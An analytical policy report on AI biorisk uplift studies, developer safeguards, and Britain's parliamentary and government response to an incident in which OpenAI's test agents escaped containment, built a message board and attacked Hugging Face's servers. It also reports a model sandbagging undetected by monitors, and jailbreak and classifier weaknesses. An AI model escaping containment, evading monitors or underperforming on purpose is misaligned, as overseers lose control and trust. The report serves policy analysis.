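In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available.

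Even the low end of that interval is more than a doubling, so the effect is very probably real, but its size is less certain. Six of the eight problem sets relied on ten people, who switched between working with and without AI. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few people found published test questions online. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did when using them, so the novices were getting less out of the models than they could have. Uplift might grow as people become better at using AI, even if the models stay the same. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards of the time.

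AI companies have run similar trials, usually with far fewer people. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. In Anthropic's trials of May 2025, Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon by a factor of about 2.5. The result contributed to the company's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards.

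In a more recent trial, the American developer Reflection asked novices to use either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift", but acknowledged that the sample was small, one result was an outlier and the study was not statistically significant. A trial like this can't show that the models provide no uplift. Because it compared two AI models, it also doesn't show how much either adds to an internet search.

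### Beginners in a laboratory

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory work. Of these, 77 could use AI and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts.

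The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety filters were switched off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the outcome.

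Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help with growing cells, which 69% of the AI group managed, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

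Hardly anyone succeeded, so the trial was less able to detect an effect than its size suggests. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it is not good evidence that the models made no difference.

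On paper, the best model of 2025 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why people with models of that generation still struggled in the laboratory:

- Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer.
- The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.
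- Much laboratory work is easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.
- Many participants did not use the models fully, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis.

As the weeks went by, people with AI found it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This suggests that people without access to AI may overestimate it, including when they speculate about what terrorists could do with a chatbot.

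The participants' task was easier than a terrorist's in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require them to combine the steps into one project. But participants could not study at home or ask another person for help, and they had less time than a determined group, which might spend years on a project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

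AISI found a similar gap between knowledge and practice. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that models did better on biology questions in AISI's tests but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. This finding does not measure how much the models help people.

| Study | Who took part | Compared with | Models | Result |
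|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | Internet only | Mid-2025 | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices at a computer | Internet only | Mid-2025 | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small group of novices writing plans | Another AI model | 2026 | No statistically significant result |
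| SecureBio | No people, only the model | Experts' scores | November 2026 | About 61%, against 21.6% for experts |

The two studies that compared people with and without AI used models that were more than a year old when McCallum spoke. The tests of newer models involved no laboratory work. This gap is hard to close because trials take longer than model tests. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days after getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra, while Hong and colleagues published their results six months after an eight-week trial.

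### How OpenAI classes its own models

In June 2025, well before the hearing, OpenAI warned that its next models could help people with little or no scientific expertise to develop biological weapons, as Fortune (2025) reported. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks, defines two levels of concern. A model reaches "High" for biology if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without people.

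McCallum's concern covers both levels, because he spoke of existing weapons and new pathogens. OpenAI accepts the concern about existing weapons for its current models. It treated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High, although it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help in this way. In 2026 it was also "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High. Its wording was firmer for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it "determined" meet the High threshold, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

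OpenAI first applied the High label in the same summer as the laboratory trial, which found little benefit for beginners. The label is compatible with that result because it was a precaution, and because OpenAI's framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021, which are easier to beat than the internet of 2025. OpenAI's "novice" also has some technical background, while half of the trial's participants came from outside the biological sciences.

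OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, has separate tests for the High and Critical levels. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly on the Critical ones. He doubted that the models deserved the Critical label for biology but was not sure, partly because a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

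OpenAI's own research gives that worry some support. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it. This makes a low score less reassuring than it used to be, though it does not show that any model has hidden its knowledge of biology.

OpenAI has also begun to measure how much its models could help with original research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the model carries out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. These tests are relevant to the Critical level because developing a new threat would require research, not just following instructions. But a simulated laboratory leaves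 out many of the practical problems that people failed to overcome in the real one.

### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate software, called classifiers, to block requests and answers that look hazardous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can also refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) says that the company uses "trust-based access" for its specialised life-science model.

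The safeguards can fail separately. When SecureBio switched off the classifiers on an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA-screening test, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request. Every version with the full safeguards blocked the requests, so the classifiers would have protected ordinary users. But SecureBio warned that people can sometimes trick classifiers and that OpenAI may disable them for trusted users.

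This case supports outside testing before release, because SecureBio found a weakness and OpenAI fixed it within weeks. It also shows that a newer model is not always safer. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help), and it adjusted what they would refuse.

### Why the experts disagree

According to Constantin, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian the day after McCallum's speech that AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". She considers well-resourced groups and states a more immediate concern than lone beginners. In her view, an attacker needs know-how, materials, equipment and a way to deliver the weapon, as well as information.

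The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo supports her view. In the 1990s it had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. The University of Cambridge likewise stresses that AI's usefulness varies between the stages of making a weapon, and that anyone developing one still has to test repeatedly in the real world. Lentzos had questioned alarming coverage before, when she, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) wrote that many headlines gave the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within any malicious person's reach.

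Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist, also thinks that AI mainly helps people who already have some skill. In *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, he describes the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise. The curve is flat for beginners and for leading experts, so the same help from AI makes the most difference to people in between. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

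This does not settle the argument, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a person's chance of completing a difficult laboratory project is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is their skill, and AI adds 1 to everyone's *x*.

| Person | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (*x* = −5) | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 points | 2.7 |
| Partly trained (*x* = −0.5) | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 points | 1.6 |
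| Expert (*x* = 4) | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points | 1.01 |

AI raises the partly trained person's chance of success by far the most in percentage points, but it raises the beginner's chance by the largest multiple. If would-be attackers at the beginner's level outnumbered those with some training by more than about 22 to 1, AI would add more successes among the beginners. The dispute is therefore partly about how many people with harmful intentions there are at each skill level, which laboratory trials cannot measure.

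Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as warning that powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that there may be many such people. People who want to cause mass death rarely have the expertise to do it, and he fears that AI will provide it. Transformer also notes that such warnings rest on limited evidence.

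The Guardian also consulted Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. He told The Cipher Brief in an interview that AI models could "lower the barriers" to creating very dangerous biological constructs, which might lead to an accident as well as a deliberate attack. Uplift studies pay little attention to accidents. A well-meaning researcher who uses AI to attempt something beyond their skill already has the laboratory and materials that Lentzos says are hard for a terrorist to get.

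Steph Guerra wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that researchers had recently shown AI could help to produce new viruses (Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*). A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). Both points fit Lentzos's view that AI amplifies expertise, but that view is not entirely comforting, because many people have scientific training and some governments have whole teams of experts. Moulange notes that the United States believes Russia, Iran and North Korea are pursuing biological weapons.

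There is also some evidence that people are trying to get such help from AI. According to Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These requests show interest, but they do not show that anyone made a weapon, and hiding a location does not prove that someone intends an attack. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in Japanese, notes that quite a few scientists think existing protections are sufficient.

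Guerra wants governments to build several layers of defence before AI's ability to help with such weapons becomes "undeniably advanced" or an attack demonstrates it. Her case is stronger because laboratory research is slow. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but if these take as long as the trial by Hong and colleagues, developers will probably have released newer models before the results appear.

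## What did Parliament and the government do next?

The Committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI the day after the hearing, and on 18 November it published a report naming ten gaps in Britain's rules. The government shared many of the MPs' aims, but by early December it had not committed to a law on frontier AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead set out four principles and said he would seek an international agreement in 2027. Of the powers the MPs wanted, controls on how companies contain and monitor their own models would probably have done the most to prevent the July break-in, but they are also among the hardest for Britain to enforce because OpenAI is an American company.

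### A long-term inquiry

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced on 14 October that it would keep its inquiry open, with no planned end, so that it could respond to events, track companies' commitments and test their accounts against independent evidence. Most select committee inquiries end with a report and a government reply. News of four more OpenAI incidents came out on 16 October. The Committee also planned to judge a government bill on cyber security against what it heard about companies' safety testing and incident reporting.

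Two other parliamentary committees had already pressed ministers. In a letter of 4 September, published by the House of Commons, Dame Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face break-in. She also asked whether he was considering new legal requirements.

Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single regulator able to enforce it. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country has an approach to AI law that is "fit for purpose" (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee wanted rules for the whole supply chain, and wanted people to know when AI plays a part in decisions about them. Liam Byrne's committee concentrated on the most capable models.

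### The case the Committee made

The Committee completed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing. The report argues for safety rules partly on the economic grounds that Britain will gain from AI only if people and businesses trust it enough to adopt it.

The report cites estimates that AI could add between about £12 billion and £38 billion a year to the economy, which at the top of the range would be £400 billion larger after ten years. The estimates are also about AI's potential effect on productivity and do not show that regulation would increase trust, so the economic argument is weaker than the headline figures make it look.

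The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites Sir Ken McCallum's speech early in its argument as evidence of misuse. It then points out that using AI to find flaws protects a service only if someone can identify the affected systems and repair them. The committee does not use his remark about an actor smarter than people in that passage.

On loss of control, the Committee relies on what AI agents have already done. They have broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. The Committee's summary names no company, but these examples also appear in OpenAI's disclosures. OpenAI's conduct therefore supports the case for new rules at least as much as Tom Duff Gordon's evidence to MPs does.

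The ten gaps are:

1. no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable;
2. no legal power to obtain access to models;
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
4. too few controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies;
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
6. no compulsory incident reporting;
7. no power to restrict or halt a deployment;
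8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models;
9. inadequate rules on liability and compensation;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

The Committee made recommendations on each gap but did not think separate powers would be enough. It said Britain may need five approaches that work together: specific laws against known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

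A law against known risks works best when legislators can predict what will go wrong, and few would have predicted that agents would turn a service for software packages into a message board, as they did in July. A general duty would not depend on such predictions. British health and safety law takes this approach, requiring employers to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable. But a developer may learn whether it did enough only when a court decides, after the harm.

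Criminal penalties for misuse fit the terrorists McCallum described much better than they fit OpenAI. Guilt under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, Britain's main law against hacking, depends on what a person knew and intended, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

### Access to models and independent checks

AISI gets access to new models only when companies agree. A legal power limited to models awaiting release would not have covered the research model behind most of the July break-in.

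Even a power covering every internal model might have changed little by itself. AISI would have found that the model was good at hacking, which OpenAI already knew and was trying to measure. The weakness was in the test environment, so a useful power would have to let inspectors examine the model, how the company runs it, and the company's records.

Independent verification would have had a better chance. Before the tests began, an outside engineer could have tried to reach the internet from the supposedly sealed environment. A simpler check would have shown that during these tests OpenAI was not running its software for reading the models' reasoning. METR and Redwood Research carried out their independent review only after the damage was done.

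The law cannot remove the limits on what inspectors can verify. AISI has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An inspector can confirm that a company has a safeguard and that it works against today's models, but cannot certify that it will work against models released next year.

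### Containment and internal use

Under this heading, the report covers training, the use of models inside a company and "enforceable containment". The last of these is closest to what went wrong in July, when OpenAI's isolation measures failed.

A law could require any company that tests a model with reduced safeguards to have working monitors, and to halt the tests after any sign of escape until someone finds the cause. Had such a law been in force, OpenAI would have had to stop its tests in late May, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face, because staff had seen an agent getting onto the internet. It would have had to stop them again after the alert of 27 June, when the on-call staff decided there was no need to halt.

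The rule would still have relied on people recognising an escape. The managers who restarted the tests on 7 July had missed the importance of the agents' message board. But a legal duty to explain the escape before restarting would have given them a reason to ask the colleagues who had already identified the cause.

Such a rule would also have a drawback, because companies test hacking ability so that they and others can prepare for it, and frequent halts would delay that work. OpenAI accepts some of this delay under the rules it adopted after the break-in. The Committee's approach would make such precautions compulsory, so a company could not drop them when it was in a hurry.

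### Compulsory reporting and the power to stop

A British duty to report would have to cover near misses, as the American bill that OpenAI supports does, because the agents are not known to have done serious damage outside OpenAI before 11 July.

Early reports would also have made it easier to identify the attacker. An authority that already knew about escapes from OpenAI's cyber security tests could have suggested whose agents were responsible as soon as Hugging Face announced the break-in, four days before the two companies worked it out. Those four days would matter more if an attack were still going on.

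The power to stop would have been of little use on its own in July, though it looks like the strongest of the Committee's proposals. The gap the report identifies concerns deployment, and an order to take GPT-5.6 Sol off the market would not have affected the research model, which had no customers. A regulator would also have needed authority over internal tests, and someone would have had to tell it about them.

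A regulator's best opportunity to intervene was in the three days between the failure of the package service on 4 July and the restart of the tests. In that time it would have had to receive a report, understand a complicated technical failure and issue an order. A more practical rule would require the company to stop testing automatically and get permission before restarting.

### Protection for whistleblowers

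British law already protects workers who reveal certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, dangers to health and safety, and breaches of a legal obligation. An AI safety failure may fit none of these. If no law requires a developer to contain its models, an employee who reveals poor containment may not be revealing a breach of a legal obligation. New legal duties on developers would therefore also widen protection for their staff.

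Better protection would probably not have changed what happened in July. Some employees knew about the escapes, but OpenAI's account suggests that they misjudged the problem or failed to pass on what they knew. No one is known to have tried to raise the alarm outside the company. Protection might have mattered more in the following weeks, when OpenAI knew about incidents that the public did not.

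The case for it rests more on the former employees' evidence of pressure to keep quiet and the three researchers who reportedly left OpenAI after sharing confidential information with an outside evaluator. A British law would mainly protect people employed in Britain, so it might not cover a researcher in San Francisco.

### The government's position before the report

Narayan had answered the Committee's questions on 8 July, three days before the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. He appeared with two other ministers at the last session of an inquiry into AI and work (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026), but by September the questions were about security.

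In his letter to Byrne of 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was examining how existing institutions and regulations needed to respond as the technology developed, and was strengthening its own resilience. He did not promise a law or rule one out.

At Labour's party conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He sounded more willing to legislate on 12 October, the day before the hearing. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and added that the government would not rely on law alone. The two statements are consistent, because he could still decide that no law was necessary.

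In the speech, Narayan compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. Laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate to enforce them. He argued that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws, and presented AISI, which has more than a hundred technical specialists, as one of them.

The history supports the Committee's position at least as well as his. The Act of 1833 gave the first factory inspectors the right to enter a mill even if the owner objected, a right that AISI lacks despite its expertise.

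### Burnham's four principles

By convention the government has two months to reply to a select committee report, which gives it until 18 January 2027. Burnham came closest to giving an early answer on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister.

AISI's two directors had warned Burnham the day before in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham quoted their view that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors called this highly uncertain. They also wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development.

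Burnham responded with four principles, or "guardrails". People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and he suggested the experts might work inside the laboratories. AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

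Byrne told him that the principles echoed much of the Committee's report. On the subjects most relevant to OpenAI, the government's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), only partly matches the report.

| Gap named by the Committee | Nearest point in the government's announcement |
|---|---|
| Access to models by law | AISI offers to evaluate companies' models |
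| Independent checks of safety claims | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks |
| Containment and internal use | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Developers are quick to report incidents |
| Power to stop a deployment | People can step in, but the text names no authority that could give the order |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None |

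None of these points creates a legal duty for an AI developer. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, but they could refuse. He had discussed the risks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, but had not yet spoken to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

Burnham did make some firm commitments. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget also put £500 million towards testing frontier AI, defending against cyber attacks with AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not show how much of this will go to each purpose, including testing.

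### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

On 30 November the government promised to pass one new law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines for poor security.

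The bill would help against both misuse and loss of control, because a well-defended hospital is harder for criminals and escaped agents to break into. But its duties fall mainly on organisations that might be attacked. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a British water company in July, the water company would have had to report the attack within a day. As the government describes the bill, OpenAI would not have had to report that its agents had escaped, so the authorities could have learned of the attack without learning whose agents were responsible.

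Burnham cited a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions as a reason to strengthen the country's defences. The Prime Minister's Office said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigations were continuing. But the bill does not yet cover government services, and the amendment the government promised would commit it only to reviewing whether to include them.

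Burnham also told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may be because victims look harder for signs of AI when it is in the news. The figures cover attacks by people using AI, so they are evidence for the bill but little evidence of whether developers can control their own agents.

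### Arguments over a new law

Narayan's most specific objection was that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that Narayan gave two reasons: the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there with the usual technology.

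John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Buyers thought the minister really meant that licensing enough material is difficult and expensive.

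A further weakness is that copyright gives the government no control over a model trained in California, though it may discourage companies from training models in Britain. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI partly for copying pictures to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but dropped that claim after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Breese also mentions reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, so a country can be harmed by frontier AI without building it.

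Uncertainty is a better reason for caution. Rough (2026) noted in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs published the day before the hearing, that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, so detailed rules written now could require the wrong precautions. The gap on evidence before release is particularly hard to close, because AISI itself thinks nobody can reliably prove that current methods will work on more powerful models. A law requiring proof might block every new model, or might encourage companies to produce impressive documents that prove very little.

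This objection is much weaker against reporting and access, which would give MPs and officials the information they lack. Parliament could require both without first settling how dangerous AI is. The Committee partly accepted the objection when it wrote that regulation must become more flexible to keep up with the technology.

The positions of OpenAI and Meta suggest that companies worry more about conflicting or unclear rules. Britain could address much of this concern by accepting the reports and test results that companies already prepare for other governments. A company that objected to Britain having the power to stop its work would be harder to satisfy, because shared paperwork would not make such an order less costly.

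Burnham told the MPs that some people in the industry had said government intervention was needed and that "even they are becoming worried" about the speed of development. This suggests that ministers could regulate without losing the industry's goodwill, although people who want governments to intervene may not want the particular law that the Committee has in mind.

The government was already developing a frontier AI bill in December 2024, according to *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024). Two years later Britain still had no such law, so ministers cannot easily argue that the July incident left them too little time to legislate.

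### What Britain cannot do alone

Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, much as the EU's AI Act covers companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. But it could not send inspectors into an American laboratory without permission or halt a training run there. If the conditions were too strict, a company could delay its British release, and its AI agents could still reach British computers over the internet.

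Open-weight models are even harder to control after release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was particularly concerned about Chinese ones, which are cheap and easy to adopt. Narayan said in October that such models made it impossible for any country to be an "isolated island". Caputo and colleagues had argued that a British law must have international scope because developers are scattered around the world and models cross borders easily.

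Britain's main opportunity is its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies, which it takes over from the United States after a summit in Miami. Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the summit, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which makes it a better forum for this than a meeting of Britain's allies.

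The Committee wants something that sounds firmer, a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. Alongside its report, it asked for written evidence on how Britain could help to secure one. A convention is normally a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it, while governments often use "compact" for a political promise. A partial precedent is the Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, which Britain, the United States and the EU signed in 2024. China did not sign it, and the text largely leaves out national security.

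A year is a short time to negotiate a treaty. An earlier Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), said that cooperation on AI seemed nearly impossible because of rapid geopolitical change, weak institutions and the imbalance between governments and companies. Its subtitle suggests that a crisis could lead to global coordination. The Hugging Face break-in frightened governments but did limited damage, so it may not have been a serious enough crisis to overcome those obstacles.

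A treaty would also need a way to check that countries were complying. The warning signs before the July attack were inside OpenAI's systems, where no foreign government could have seen them. The treaty could require each country to collect incident reports from its own developers and share the urgent ones. Britain could then have learned of the escapes in June without sending anyone into an American laboratory, if the United States had agreed to pass the reports on.
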